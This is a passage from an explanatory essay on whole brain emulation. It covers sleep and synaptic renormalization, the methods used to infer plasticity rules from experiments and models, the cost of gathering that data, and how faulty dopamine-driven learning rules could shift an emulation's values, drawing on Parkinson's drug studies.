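A sleeping brain uses the same neurons as a waking one, but in a different chemical state. The neuromodulator levels in the table come from *Neuronal firing rates diverge during REM and homogenize during non-REM*.

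| | Waking | Non-REM sleep | REM sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acetylcholine | High | Low | High |
| Noradrenaline, serotonin and histamine | High | Low | Low |
| Slow waves in the cortex | Rare | Prominent in deep sleep | Mostly absent |
| Sharp-wave ripples | During quiet rest | Frequent | Rare |

If the forward dynamics are accurate, slow waves and ripples should appear without extra programming once neuromodulator levels change. This would be a useful but demanding test of the emulation. Slow waves depend on ion channels that matter much less during waking, spindles need a working thalamus, and the brainstem and hypothalamus have to switch between states at the right times. An emulation of the cortex alone would need artificial versions of all of these.

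The update rules must also respond to the switch between waking and sleep. Homer1a can weaken synapses only when noradrenaline is low and adenosine is high, and calcium levels change during sleep. With the wrong rule for sleep, an emulation could lose each night what it learned during the day.

The emulation also needs a signal of how much sleep it needs. In the classic model, a single quantity called Process S rises during waking and falls during sleep:

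dS/dt = (1 − S)/τ_w while awake

dS/dt = −S/τ_s while asleep.

In people, τ_w is typically about 18 hours and τ_s about 4 hours. With 16 hours awake and 8 asleep, S cycles between 0.62 at bedtime and 0.08 in the morning. If a person misses one night of sleep, S reaches 0.90 by the next bedtime, and eight hours of sleep bring it back to 0.12.

This equation would be easy to program, but *Global sleep homeostasis reflects temporally and spatially integrated local cortical neuronal activity* notes that nobody is certain what S represents physically. The classic model also makes S rise at the same rate whatever the animal does, while Xu and colleagues found that waking's effect on criticality depended on the circumstances. Fly studies have proposed candidates for S in the synapses. *Active zone plasticity couples sleep need to presynaptic hypophosphorylation*, for instance, found fewer phosphate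 groups on synaptic proteins in flies with a greater need for sleep. A programmed timer could put an emulation to sleep on schedule without measuring whatever sleep is supposed to repair.

Even the starting adenosine level is hard to set. Adenosine rises sharply when brain tissue runs short of oxygen, so a scan might measure a level that suggests an extreme need for sleep but results more from dying than from how long the person had been awake.

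### What human sleep loss suggests

People who miss sleep first lose attention, and they also learn less. In 2007 Seung-Schik Yoo and colleagues showed pictures to volunteers who had missed a night's sleep. Two days later, even after two nights to recover, the volunteers recognized fewer of the pictures than people who had slept normally. When Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited volunteers to four or six hours in bed for two weeks, the volunteers' performance kept getting worse, but their ratings of their own sleepiness soon stopped rising much. An emulation's report that it felt fine would therefore be poor evidence that it was unimpaired.

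Rats kept awake almost continuously die within a few weeks, but the cause may be in the body, which an emulation lacks or has only in simplified form. REM sleep may be less essential than the models imply, because some older antidepressants suppress it almost completely for months without obvious harm to memory.

A tired person's problems have at least two possible sources. Synapses may have grown too strong, as the renormalization hypothesis holds, or adenosine, which signals the need for sleep, may itself be slowing the brain down. Caffeine relieves tiredness by blocking adenosine receptors, but it does not replace sleep. A builder could easily delete the effects of adenosine and produce an emulation that never felt tired. But in Diering and colleagues' mice, blocking one type of adenosine receptor stopped Homer1a from building up at synapses during sleep deprivation. Deleting adenosine's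 effects might therefore also remove one of the processes that correct overly strong synapses.

An emulation could go without sleep for a subjective year. Volunteers in the longest documented experiments stayed awake for about 11 days, and even then they probably slipped into moments of sleep, so human experience is no guide to what would happen to the emulation.

### Could software replace sleep?

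A builder who wants a faithful copy of a person has little reason to replace sleep, since sleeping is part of what the person does. If the emulation ran at ten times normal speed during the night, eight subjective hours of sleep would take 48 minutes of real time. A substitute is more attractive if the emulation has to work without interruption or if the builder can't get it to sleep naturally.

Renormalization looks easier to replace. Software can read and change every weight, so it could reduce them all once a day. The difficulty is choosing which weights to reduce. Suppose a neuron ends the day with 20 strong synapses of weight 2 and 80 weak ones of weight 1, for a total of 120, and the target total is 100.

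| Method | Strong synapses | Weak synapses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Reduce all equally | 1.67 | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| Reduce only the weak ones | 2.00 | 0.75 | 2.7 |

Both methods reach the target, but the second makes the neuron respond more selectively to its strong inputs. It would also erode any new memory that still depended on weak synapses. De Vivo and colleagues' data support something like the second method, but Diering and colleagues' data do not, so a builder would be deciding what the emulation forgets without knowing what a brain would forget.

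Another option is to reproduce only the important part of sleep. In 2026 Kort Driessen and colleagues made neurons in parts of the cortex of awake mice switch on and off together, as they do in deep sleep. NIH's *Researchers trigger sleep's restorative effect in parts of the awake brain* calls the effect restorative, and de Chassey (2026) reports that the treatment lowered the animals' need for sleep and improved their memory. Cirelli, who worked on the study, told de Chassey that the on and off patterns "are what really matter". If this is correct, an emulation might be able to rest one region at a time while the others kept working, much as dolphins sleep with half the brain at a time. The result needs confirmation from a laboratory that did not propose the hypothesis it supports.

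Even unstructured activity may help. In the model in *Emergent functions of noise-driven spontaneous activity*, outside stimuli pushed a network away from the critical point. Random activity without stimuli brought it back and prolonged its memory of repeated stimuli. In 2022, Timothy Tadros and colleagues applied a similar idea to artificial neural networks that had learned several tasks in turn. After each new task, they ran the network on noise with a Hebbian rule, and it recovered much of what it had forgotten about earlier tasks.

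Systems consolidation would be harder to replace. Software could record an emulation's activity during the day and play parts of it back into the cortex, mixed with older recordings. But there would be no recordings from before the emulation started, so the emulation would have to replay its oldest memories spontaneously. The builder would also need a rule for choosing what to replay. Living brains seem to favour new, rewarding or frightening experiences, and a different selection would gradually give the emulation different lasting memories.

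## Recovering the rules from experiments and recordings

Researchers have to infer learning rules because no instrument measures them directly. They can record the activity of some neurons, the size or strength of some synapses, and the animal's behavior, then look for an equation that links them. An emulation needs equations that cover every type of synapse, in waking and in sleep, and hold for years. Existing methods fall well short of this, for different reasons.

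### Stimulating synapses

The best-known rules, such as Bi and Poo's timing curve, come from stimulating neurons in a dish or a slice. Because the experimenter controls the activity, there is little doubt about what caused a change in synaptic strength. However, the fitted curve may hold only under the conditions of the experiment, as the experiments at different calcium levels showed. Slice experiments also can't show what a synapse would do the next day, since slices usually survive for only hours.

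A more precise technique leaves out the presynaptic neuron. Experimenters add an inactive form of the transmitter glutamate and use a laser to activate it at a single spine. *Bidirectional in vivo structural dendritic spine plasticity revealed by two-photon glutamate uncaging* describes the first use of this method to study spine plasticity in a living brain, in the visual cortex of mice. Repeated pulses enlarged 22 per cent of the spines, compared with 95 per cent in slices of hippocampus. The spines that grew did so by about as much as those in slices, and over a similar time. Slower pulses shrank 35 per cent of spines, about the same share as in slices.

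If a builder applied the slice result to living cortex, spines would therefore grow about four times too often but shrink about as often as they should, which would upset the balance between strengthening and weakening. The comparison is also between living cortex and hippocampal slices, so it is unclear whether the type of preparation or the brain region matters. The team also had to remove magnesium from the fluid to make spines grow, which does not happen in a living brain.

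### Watching synapses in living animals

Repeated imaging of spines has shown how long they last, and it can also help explain why they change. *Local and global predictors of synapse elimination during motor learning* describes experiments in which neurons in the motor cortex of mice carried a sensor that glows when glutamate arrives. The researchers could see how active each synapse was and whether it later disappeared. They can use such data to fit a statistical model that predicts a synapse's fate from its own activity and that of its neighbours.

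The sensor detects the release of glutamate, but not how strongly the receiving neuron responds, so it doesn't measure the synaptic weight. The microscope also covers only a few branches of each neuron, and most of the inputs that made the neuron fire are out of view. An active neighbour may therefore seem to have made a synapse grow, even though both were responding to something else.

Imaging can still rule out some candidate rules. The review *Advances in two-photon imaging for monitoring neural activity in behaving mice* reports that about a third of the new spines formed early in learning appear in clusters, mostly neighbouring pairs. A rule that treats each synapse separately would not predict this. The Transmitter's *Memory* page reports a study in which Hebb's rule did not explain how hippocampal connections shifted as mice learned to navigate a virtual environment. Behavioural-timescale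 plasticity, which links events seconds apart, is an obvious alternative.

### Inferring a rule from familiar images

In 2015 Sukbin Lim, Nicolas Brunel and colleagues inferred a learning rule without observing any synapses. They used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps recognize objects, made while monkeys looked at new images and at images they had seen many times.

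The new and familiar images were different, so the researchers could not compare a neuron's response to one image before and after learning. Instead, they matched the responses to the two sets by rank, assuming that learning keeps them in the same order. For example, suppose a neuron's responses to five new images are 2, 4, 6, 10 and 30 spikes per second, and its responses to five familiar ones are 1, 3, 4, 8 and 36. The changes are then −1, −1, −2, −2 and +6. Inputs that made the neuron fire weakly seem to have lost strength, and those that made it fire strongly seem to have gained strength, with the boundary between 10 and 30 spikes per second.

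SciTechDaily's *Neuroscientists Observe Signs of Synaptic Plasticity Emerging in a Living Brain* (2015) reports that the real data showed a threshold of this kind, which the BCM rule predicts. David Sheinberg, who supplied some of the recordings, said he had not told the modellers about his own interest in that theory.

This is good evidence about how plasticity depends on the receiving neuron's firing rate in adult animals using their brains normally. The analysis provides much less information about the sending neuron, and none about the order of single spikes. A before-and-after comparison also can't show how fast the threshold moves, which determines whether a network stays stable. Weaker responses to familiar images could also come partly from stronger inhibition or loss of interest.

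### Fitting a rule to activity and choices

A newer approach uses the whole course of learning. Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, proceed as follows:

1. They build a model network and give it the same stimuli that the animal received.
2. They let its weights change according to a rule with adjustable coefficients.
3. They compare the model's activity, or its choices, with the recorded ones at every time step.
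4. They calculate how a small change in each coefficient would affect the mismatch, adjust the coefficients to reduce it, and repeat.

The last step is gradient descent, the method that trains most artificial neural networks. Here it adjusts the learning rule, while the rule adjusts the weights. In one version, the rule is a sum of terms

θ × xᵃ × yᵇ × wᶜ,

where x and y are the activities of the two neurons, w is the weight, and each power can be 0, 1 or 2. That makes 27 terms, each with its own coefficient θ.

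To test the method, the team generated artificial recordings with a known rule, Oja's rule, which is Δw = xy − y²w. The first term is Hebbian, and the second weakens strong synapses so that they don't grow without limit. The fit gave these two terms coefficients close to 1 and −1 and set the other 25 close to zero. It still worked well with recordings from only half the neurons, but it produced the wrong coefficients when the recordings were both sparse and noisy. The test conditions were also favorable, because the model had exactly the same wiring as the network that generated the data.

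The same method can use behaviour alone, which is much easier to record. Mehta and colleagues simulated animals that accepted or rejected stimuli and sometimes received a reward, then fitted the rule only to the animals' choices. The table shows some of the results. An R² of 1 means that the fitted model's weights changed exactly as the true ones did. The last column is a standard measure of how well the model predicted the choices. In the formulas, r is the reward signal.

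| True rule (Δw) | R² for the weights | Choices explained |
|---|---|---|
| x × r | 0.78 | 62% |
| x × r − 0.05w | 0.70 | 52% |
| x × r² − 0.05y | 0.96 | 34% |
| x × y × w × r − 0.05r | 0.41 | 84% |

The model that explained the choices best had the least accurate weights. When the team lengthened the sessions from 240 to 960 trials, the share of behaviour explained rose from 62 to 74 per cent, but the R² for the weights fell from 0.78 to 0.53, possibly because of overfitting. These figures are averages of only three runs, so the exact values may be unreliable. Even so, judging an emulation's learning rule by how well it predicts choices could easily lead someone to pick the wrong rule.

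Mehta and colleagues then applied the method to 18 real fruit flies. Each fly repeatedly chose between two odours in a Y-shaped arena. The odours had different chances of reward, which changed from time to time. In the model, all the learning took place in the mushroom body, the fly's main centre for learning about smells. A rule with weight decay fitted the flies' choices better than one without it (p = 0.00005). The decay was slightly slower than the learning, which is consistent with how fast flies forget in other experiments.

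Adithya Rajagopalan and colleagues had analyzed the same flies earlier, but they could not have detected this because their statistical method didn't allow the change in a weight to depend on the weight itself. A rule that compared each reward with the fly's recent average reward seemed to fit better still, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.067).

The finding is useful because forgetting is easy to leave out of an emulation, and the omission becomes obvious later. But the study did not measure synapses. A fly that became less hungry or explored more during the session might also seem to forget, and a model that can change only at its synapses would have to fit that behavior as a synaptic change.

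### Searching for rules automatically

Some researchers specify what a network should do and let a computer search for rules that make it do so, without starting from recordings. Jordan, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving interpretable plasticity for spiking networks*, evolved short formulas that people could understand. Others search for the best coefficients in a fixed formula.

Confavreux, Agnes and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules*, used an evolutionary search of this second type. The computer generates a group of candidate rules, runs each in simulated networks, scores the results, and draws the next group from near the best ones. Their simplest rule has four terms:

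- α, the change at every presynaptic spike
- β, the change at every postsynaptic spike
- γ, an extra change when a postsynaptic spike follows a presynaptic one
- κ, an extra change when a presynaptic spike follows a postsynaptic one.

Six numbers define each rule, including two time constants for the traces. In a network of 10,000 neurons, the search found a rule for the synapses from inhibitory to excitatory neurons that kept excitatory activity at 10 spikes per second. The rule did not match any that experimenters had reported. In another task, the network had to respond more strongly to a familiar stimulus than to a new one. Two searches from the same starting point found rules with quite different timing windows, and both solved the task.

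Some of the more flexible rules kept firing at the target rate during the search but made activity swing widely when the network ran for longer. In one case, most neurons either fell silent or fired at unrealistic rates, and inhibitory weights jumped between zero and their maximum within milliseconds. The score had not penalized any of these faults, so when the team noticed one, they had to write a new score and start the search again.

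### Filtering millions of rules

Confavreux, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-learning families of plasticity rules in recurrent spiking networks using simulation-based inference*, avoid these restarts. Their method, filter simulation-based inference, looks for all the rules that meet a set of conditions rather than for the single best one. In outline, it works like this:

1. Draw many rules at random from a broad range and simulate a network with each.
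2. Check each network against one simple condition, such as a plausible firing rate.
3. Train a statistical model to estimate which regions of the range contain rules that pass.
4. Draw new rules mainly from those regions, add another condition, and repeat.

The third step relies on Bayes' rule. If θ stands for the numbers that define a rule, then

p(θ | pass) = p(pass | θ) × p(θ) / p(pass).

If the first draw covers two regions equally, and half the rules in one region pass but only 1 per cent in the other, the next draw will take 98 per cent of its rules from the region where half passed. A researcher who later notices that the weights behave strangely can add a condition about weights and keep all the earlier work.

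The team let each rule depend on the weight, the voltage, groups of three spikes and the activity of neighbouring synapses. Out of millions of possible rules, they found thousands of distinct combinations that kept activity and weights within biologically plausible limits.

Confavreux, Harrington and colleagues (2025), in *Memory by a thousand rules*, extended the search to four rules at once, one for each type of connection in a network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. The type depends on which kind of neuron sends and which receives. They required only that the four rules together keep the network stable under a range of conditions, and they found thousands of sets that did.

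Although the team had not selected for memory, simple forms of it appeared in nearly all of these networks. Many could tell a new stimulus from a familiar one, for instance, probably because any rule that holds activity steady will dampen the response to a repeated input, leaving the response to a new one relatively strong. In a further search, the team found rules that produced more complex behaviour, including replay.

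Most of the rules were unstable on their own, so *Memory by a thousand rules* gives reason to be cautious about studying one type of synapse at a time. A modeller who tested the brain's true rule for excitatory synapses in a network where nothing else could change might see runaway activity and reject the rule.

### Different formulas, similar performance

Stability is a weak requirement, but requiring the network to perform a real task might narrow the choice of rules. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Heterogeneous Synaptic Plasticity Rules via Large-Scale Neural Evolution*, tried this with a model of the mouse visual cortex that had 3,000 neurons of 17 types, and so 289 possible types of connection. The network had to signal whether each image differed from the one before. Each rule combined up to 25 terms, with separate coefficients for each type of connection, which gave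 more than 2,600 adjustable numbers.

The team evolved 4,000 rules for 150 generations and scored them on task performance, simplicity and how realistic the network's activity was. Nearly half of the 70 rules that passed the final selection used the simplest formula, in which the weight changes by a fixed amount whenever the presynaptic neuron fires, whatever the postsynaptic neuron does. The best rule of this kind was right 70.3 per cent of the time. The best rule overall, which had five terms, including one that involved reward, was right 71.9 per cent of the time. Real mice score about 60 per cent on one version of the task and 73 per cent on the other.

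Each score came from 400 test trials, so its typical error from chance alone is about 2.3 percentage points. The task therefore can't distinguish a rule with no Hebbian term and no reward signal from a much richer one.

The two might behave very differently if they kept running. In the main tests, the network learned for 100 trials before the team switched plasticity off. As written, the simplest formula always moves the weights of a given type of connection in the same direction. If it ran long enough, every active synapse of that type would end up at the same limit. The network would then lose whatever it had stored in the differences between those synapses, even though its firing rates might still look healthy.

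The search may also have built part of the task's solution into the rules. All the candidates evolved on this task, and afterwards they needed about 5,000 times fewer examples than a standard training method that started from scratch. Ye and colleagues suggest that evolution may have prepared real brains for some tasks in the same way. This is a danger for an emulation, because a rule tuned to one task may be useless for the next.

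### Why success does not identify the rule

Biologists call it degeneracy when different mechanisms produce the same result. An averaging argument that Confavreux and colleagues use for their four-term rule shows how easily it arises. Take synapses between excitatory neurons that all fire independently at the same average rate R. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the decay times of the presynaptic and postsynaptic traces. The average change in a weight is then

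(α + β) × R + (γτ₁ + κτ₂) × R²,

and it is zero when

R = −(α + β)/(γτ₁ + κτ₂).

Six numbers define the rule, but the firing rate depends on only two combinations of them. For example, two invented rules each have α + β = 0.2 and both decay times set to 20 milliseconds. Rule A has γ = 0.5 and κ = −1.5, and rule B has γ = −1.5 and κ = 0.5.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which the network settles | 10 per second | 10 per second |
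| Change if the presynaptic neuron fires 10 ms first | +0.50 | −0.71 |
| Change if the postsynaptic neuron fires 10 ms first | −0.71 | +0.50 |

Both rules hold the rate at 10 spikes per second, because weights shrink when neurons fire faster than that and grow when they fire slower. But their timing windows are mirror images, so if the network experienced a sequence of events, rule A would strengthen connections from neurons active earlier to those active later, and rule B would strengthen connections in the opposite direction. In a real network, neurons don't fire independently, so average activity under the two rules would not match exactly. Even so, a builder who checked only average activity could install a rule that learned sequences in reverse.

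More recordings don't necessarily help identify a plasticity rule. Mehta and colleagues point out that data in which x is always 0 or 1 can't distinguish x from x². If an emulated neuron fired at twice the highest recorded rate, a rule using x would change the weight twice as much as it did at that rate, and a rule using x² would change it four times as much. They expect unlimited data to single out one rule, but acknowledge that their method can fail to do so even with a lot of data.

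Degeneracy between two rules wouldn't matter if they gave the same result in every situation the emulation met. But an emulation is likely to meet situations that no laboratory animal did, because it may have a virtual body and unusual senses, and it may run for decades of subjective time.

The review *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* argues that animals can learn about equally well through different combinations of plasticity, which may vary between animals and even between trials. If so, averaging measurements from many animals could produce a rule that none of them uses.

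### Data that would separate the candidates

Rules that produce the same activity often do so with different weights, so measuring synapses as well as activity should eliminate many candidate rules. *Discovering plasticity rules for learning and resilience in neural circuits* (Bell, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology used a virus to disrupt HVC, a brain area the birds need for singing. The birds lost their song but recovered it within about two weeks.

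Bell simulated the recovery with several rules. Standard homeostatic rules, which act on each neuron separately, restored regular activity, so recordings of activity alone would not have ruled them out. But they did not reproduce the changes that the experimenters had measured at the synapses. A rule that responded to the activity of the whole local population, and that brought previously silent neurons into the circuit, reproduced both the regular activity and the synaptic changes.

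Control experiments can also distinguish between rules. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a simulated fly with the wiring of a real brain and nerve cord. The modellers let dopamine change the synapses that carry odour signals out of the mushroom body. Twenty simulated flies received an odour together with dopamine six times, 20 received dopamine alone, and 20 had no plasticity. After training, every fly in the first two groups responded differently from every fly without plasticity.

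Emulated flies that received dopamine alone changed their behaviour as much as those that received both odour and dopamine (P = 0.49). The dopamine-gated rule altered behaviour through the emulated synapses, which frozen-weight models cannot do, but the flies had not learned to connect the odour with the dopamine, as real flies do. Without the dopamine-only group, the change would have looked like this kind of learning. A dopamine-gated rule in the right wiring is therefore not enough to reproduce it.

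Researchers could use a large set of candidate rules to choose their next experiment. They could simulate possible experiments with every surviving rule, carry out the one on which the rules disagree most, and discard the rules that predicted the wrong result. If each experiment eliminated half the candidates, 12 experiments would reduce 4,000 rules to one. Real experiments are noisier than this assumes, and the true rule may not be among the 4,000. But this approach would still be far more efficient than recording more activity on which the rules already agree.

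The most informative experiments would probably change activity in ways that rarely happen naturally, such as reversing the order in which two groups of neurons fire, and then track both synapses and behaviour for days. Researchers should also leave some conditions out of the fitting and use them to test the rule. If a rule fitted only to data from waking animals correctly predicted what happened during sleep, it would deserve much more trust than one adjusted to fit both.

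### How many measurements, and at what cost

A 2026 memo on the feasibility of whole brain emulation describes the data that a builder would ideally have. Each entry would record a neuron's type, state and inputs, and the new state it reached after a given time. According to the memo, recordings that average over thousands of neurons probably can't provide this data, because many different rules would produce the same average.

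To obtain one entry, a laboratory would grow a human neuron from stem cells, stimulate it in a known chemical environment, preserve it after a set time and read out its molecules under a microscope. The memo gives a rough cost estimate of $30 to $100 per neuron, which its author made with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

| Measurements | Estimated cost of a one-year programme |
|---|---|
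| 10,000 | About $5 million |
| 1 million | About $100 million |
| 10 million | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | $5–10 billion |

Scanning one human brain would cost about $4 billion by the memo's estimate, so recovering the rules could cost a small fraction of the scan or more than twice as much. Researchers worked out the classic timing curves from around a hundred recordings per synapse type, but no one has tried to work out the complete rules for even one type of neuron.

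A million measurements would run out quickly. Suppose a laboratory tests each of 500 types of neuron with 20 patterns of input, in five chemical states, at five points in time. That makes 250,000 combinations and allows only four measurements of each, which is very few given how much synapses vary. If the result also depended on which of 100 types of neuron sent the input, the same plan would need 100 million measurements. The best way to save money would be to find a common mechanism, such as the calcium model, that predicts the results for most combinations, so that laboratories don't have to test them.

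Reading the molecules destroys the neuron, so experimenters could read each neuron only once. They would have to infer how a synapse changes by comparing different neurons preserved at different times, which adds noise. Neurons grown from stem cells also take one to three months to mature, and even then they lack the surroundings of a living brain. The experiments on calcium levels and glutamate release show how much those surroundings can matter.

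An alternative is to simulate the molecules inside a synapse in detail, which would show the whole course of a change rather than only the end. But the memo estimates that each simulated measurement would cost between $20,000 and $2 million with present methods, and the simulation's accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the reaction rates used in it.

### Are the rules the same in everyone?

How much the rules differ between people determines whether these costs recur for each new emulation. According to the memo, most individual differences lie in the wiring, so the field could pay to recover the rules once and then reuse them. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap also seems to assume this.

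Several things that vary between people affect learning. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedative, impair the formation of new memories. Catherine Woolley and colleagues reported in 1990 that the number of spines on some hippocampal neurons in female rats rises and falls with the hormonal cycle over a few days. Variants of the gene for COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, may affect memory and thinking, although studies disagree about how much.

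The age of the animals studied also matters. In *Learning-Dependent Dendritic Spine Plasticity Is Reduced in the Aged Mouse Cortex* (2020), Huang, Zhou and colleagues found that learning changed spines less in old mice than in younger ones. Old mice also seemed to lose spines faster in general. Many of the people whose brains are preserved will be old when they die. An emulation that used rules from young animals or freshly grown neurons might learn better than the person had in recent years. The person might welcome that, but the emulation would be less faithful.

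These examples don't all contradict the memo. A drug or hormone may change one of the rule's inputs without changing the rule itself. If the emulation's rule includes the relevant receptors and chemicals, the same equation could describe a person with and without a sedative. A rule fitted only to spikes has no term for the sedative, so it would seem to change between people or from day to day.

Genes, by contrast, can alter the constants in the equation. The form of the rule could be the same in everyone while its constants varied from person to person, and small variations could matter. If one person's strengthening constant were 11 per cent higher than the one in Bi and Poo's review, unrelated spikes would slightly strengthen a synapse instead of weakening it.

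Preserved tissue contains the person's DNA, so a builder could read the variants from it. The memo describes a hypothetical chain of models that would predict a person's proteins from their genes, and their learning rules from those proteins. If that worked, each new person would require little extra effort. Nobody can yet do the last step, from proteins to learning rules, for even one type of human synapse. Without that step, a laboratory would have to measure neurons with many different genetic backgrounds, and perhaps grow some from each person's own cells.

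## How wrong learning rules could change what an emulation values

People want emulations partly because they might supply human judgement where few would trust another kind of machine. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay on making powerful AI systems serve human interests, starts from the idea that a faster copy of a person would normally still care about that person. It suggests this may be essentially the only case in which a more intelligent agent can closely share the goals of a less intelligent one. Others have proposed copying trusted people so that more of them can work on dangerous problems, or studying an emulation as a working example of human values.

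All these proposals depend on the emulation keeping its values, or at least changing them only as the original person would have. A good scan captures the values the person held at preservation, but how they change afterwards depends on the update rules. An error in those rules could cause value change, a lasting shift in what the emulation wants, avoids or judges to be right. One critic of emulation research imagines a copy that is just like a human for 30 seconds but slowly becomes alien because its builders filled gaps in the biology with non-human learning algorithms.

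The evidence is indirect, and comes from models of learning and from people whose brain chemistry has changed.

### Three routes to value change

A wrong rule could drive some groups of neurons to fire constantly or fall silent. If this happened across the whole brain, the emulation would have something like a seizure or a coma, which nobody would mistake for a change in its values. A smaller failure in a region that handles motivation could leave speech and memory intact. If the dopamine neurons fell nearly silent, for example, the emulation might lose interest in most of what it used to care about. Parkinson's disease destroys many of these neurons, and apathy is a common symptom. In 2010 Stéphane Thobois and colleagues described patients who stopped taking dopamine drugs after brain surgery. The patients' compulsive behaviour improved, but their apathy got worse.

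Biased reward learning is harder to notice, because every neuron can fire at a normal rate while the emulation learns the wrong lessons from experience. It might learn too much from success and too little from failure, or give too much weight to approval, and each change would look like ordinary learning.

Wrong learning rules could also change an emulation's values by making it lose old memories or fail to revise them. People's values depend partly on what they remember, such as a promise or the reason they gave up drinking. If synaptic changes fade too quickly, the emulation could forget that reason and later lose its resolve not to drink. If synapses are too rigid, it could be stuck with attitudes that no longer fit. When an animal learns that a sound no longer predicts a shock, the old fear memory mostly survives and a new memory suppresses it, which is why the fear often returns later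 or in a different place. An emulation that formed new memories poorly might therefore keep fears that the original person would have overcome.

This last route may be slower than it sounds. A motorcycle accident left a Canadian man known as K.C. with no memory of any event in his life. Endel Tulving reported in 1993 that K.C. could still describe his own personality much as his mother described it. Traits can evidently persist from day to day without memories of particular events. But K.C.'s injury spared many of the brain areas that hold habits and general knowledge, while a faulty consolidation rule could affect all of them.

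### How dopamine trains wants and habits

Dopamine is often the third signal in a three-factor rule. The standard theory is that it reports how much better or worse things turned out than the brain expected. *Nonhuman gamblers*, a review of gambling research in animals and robots, explains that this prediction error updates both the expectation and the choice of action. In simple form,

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

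V(now) becomes V(now) + αδ.

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the reward the brain expects from the present situation, and V(next) is the reward it expects from the next one. The constant γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less, and α sets the speed of learning.

Suppose a monkey gets fruit juice worth 1 after a light comes on, and the learning rate α is 0.1. At first the monkey expects nothing, so the error is 1 and the expectation rises to 0.1. After 22 trials the expectation is about 0.9 and the error has fallen to about 0.1. *Disordered gambling*, a review of behavioural addiction, describes Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys, which fit this pattern. Dopamine cells first fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted the juice and no longer fired at the juice itself.

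Dopamine also helps build habits by strengthening the connections that led to a rewarded action. After enough repetition, the situation alone can trigger the action. Experimenters test for this by making the reward unattractive, usually by letting the animal eat its fill. An animal acting on habit keeps pressing the lever that delivers the food. How much an animal wants something can also change without a change in how much it enjoys it. Kent Berridge and colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine still made their usual expressions of pleasure when sugar touched their tongues, although they would not go and get food. A dopamine error might make an emulation pursue things that it doesn't enjoy.

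A bias arises easily if the rule learns at different speeds from good and bad surprises. Take an invented bet that costs 0.5 and pays either 1 or nothing. Let p be the chance of winning, α₊ the learning speed after a win and α₋ the speed after a loss. The learned value of the bet stops changing, on average, at

V = pα₊/[pα₊ + (1 − p)α₋].

| Speed of learning from wins, relative to losses | Learned value, 40% chance of winning | Learned value, 60% chance of winning | What the emulation does |
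|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.25 | 0.43 | Refuses both bets |
| Equal | 0.40 | 0.60 | Takes only the good bet |
| 1.5 times | 0.50 | 0.69 | Takes the good bet, has no preference about the bad one |
| Twice | 0.57 | 0.75 | Takes both bets |

More experience would not correct these values, because experience leads to them. The emulation described in the bottom row could lose money for years and still expect the next bet to pay. However, a dopamine error that inflated the value of every option by the same amount would not change the emulation's preferences, because choices depend on the differences between those values.

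Most of the evidence for this theory involves juice, food or money. The theory probably applies to some social values too, because approval and guilt can act as rewards and punishments. But people also change their moral views after hearing an argument, and a single equation for prediction errors doesn't describe that.

### Compulsive behaviour in Parkinson's disease

Dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly, relieve the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. Some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. These impulse-control disorders are close to a natural experiment on altered reward learning in adults.

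The largest study is DOMINION, which Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published in 2010. The researchers randomly selected 3,090 patients during scheduled visits to clinics in the United States and Canada and gave each a semistructured interview, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, which notes that a manufacturer supported the work. The researchers found at least one disorder in 13.6 per cent of patients, with rates of 17.1 per cent among those on an agonist and 6.9 per cent among the others. Levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, had a weaker association with the disorders.

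A single interview can't show whether the drug or the behaviour came first. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2018) therefore followed 411 people over time, all of whom had had the disease for no more than five years at the start, according to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s patients may be higher than thought*. The five-year cumulative incidence was about 46 per cent, according to the summary Corvol (2018) deposited with the data. This is much higher than DOMINION's 13.6 per cent partly because it counts everyone who developed a disorder during the five years, not just those who had one on a particular day.

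The disorders were 4.23 times as common in people who had ever taken an agonist, although the confidence interval is wide (1.78 to 10.09). The risk rose with both dose and length of treatment, and the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped the drug. Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence that the drug caused the disorders, even though the treatment wasn't randomly assigned.

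Parkinson's disease alone doesn't seem to cause impulse control disorders. Two comparisons of newly diagnosed, untreated patients with healthy people found no difference in symptoms of these disorders, and people who take the same drugs for restless legs syndrome can also develop them. In a Spanish cohort, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* found the disorders in 12.7 per cent of 613 patients and 1.6 per cent of 179 people without Parkinson's. The risk again rose with the agonist dose.

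Experiments on learning suggest a mechanism. Untreated patients learn normally from punishment but poorly from reward. Agonists tend to reverse this, which moves patients towards the bottom row of the betting table. In a brain-scanning experiment, patients who already had a disorder learned faster from gains when taking an agonist.

The delay before the disorder appears also suggests learning. In 2013 Bastiaens and colleagues reported that 39 per cent of a small group of patients on agonists developed a disorder over four years, with a median onset 23 months after starting treatment. Drug levels become steady within days or weeks, so something slower must be happening. Gradual learning could explain the delay, but so could the disease's progression or the dose increases that doctors often make over those months.

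Most people on agonists in DOMINION had no disorder when interviewed. In the Spanish cohort, patients with a disorder were more likely to have had impulsive personalities or similar problems before. Living in the United States rather than Canada was another risk factor in DOMINION, perhaps because of differences in opportunity. The same error in an emulation's dopamine system could therefore affect two people very differently, and the effect might depend on what their virtual surroundings offered.

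### Addiction as a learning error

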